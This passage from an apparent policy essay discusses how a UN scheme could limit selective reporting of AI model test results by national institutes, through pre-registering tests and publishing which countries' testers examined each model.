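A harder problem is that an institute could report reassuring results and withhold alarming ones. Some secrecy is reasonable. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute recommends openness about methods but would withhold dangerous biological or hacking material. The UN could reduce the risk of selective reporting by registering each test before it starts, recording the model, the question and the date the result is due. If no report appeared by then, everyone would know a result was missing. This would work for tests the UN commissions, but a government could still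 run others in secret.

The scheme would be weakest when a government tests its own country's models, because that is where it has the most to hide. Suppose the United States allowed only its own centre to test a new closed model. The UN could refuse to count a single result from the developer's home country as independent, and could publish a list of which countries' testers had examined each model. Before signing a contract, a health ministry in Nairobi could then see that no other country's testers had checked the model. But the UN could not tell the ministry whether the American result was right, and neither could a UN laboratory without access to the model.
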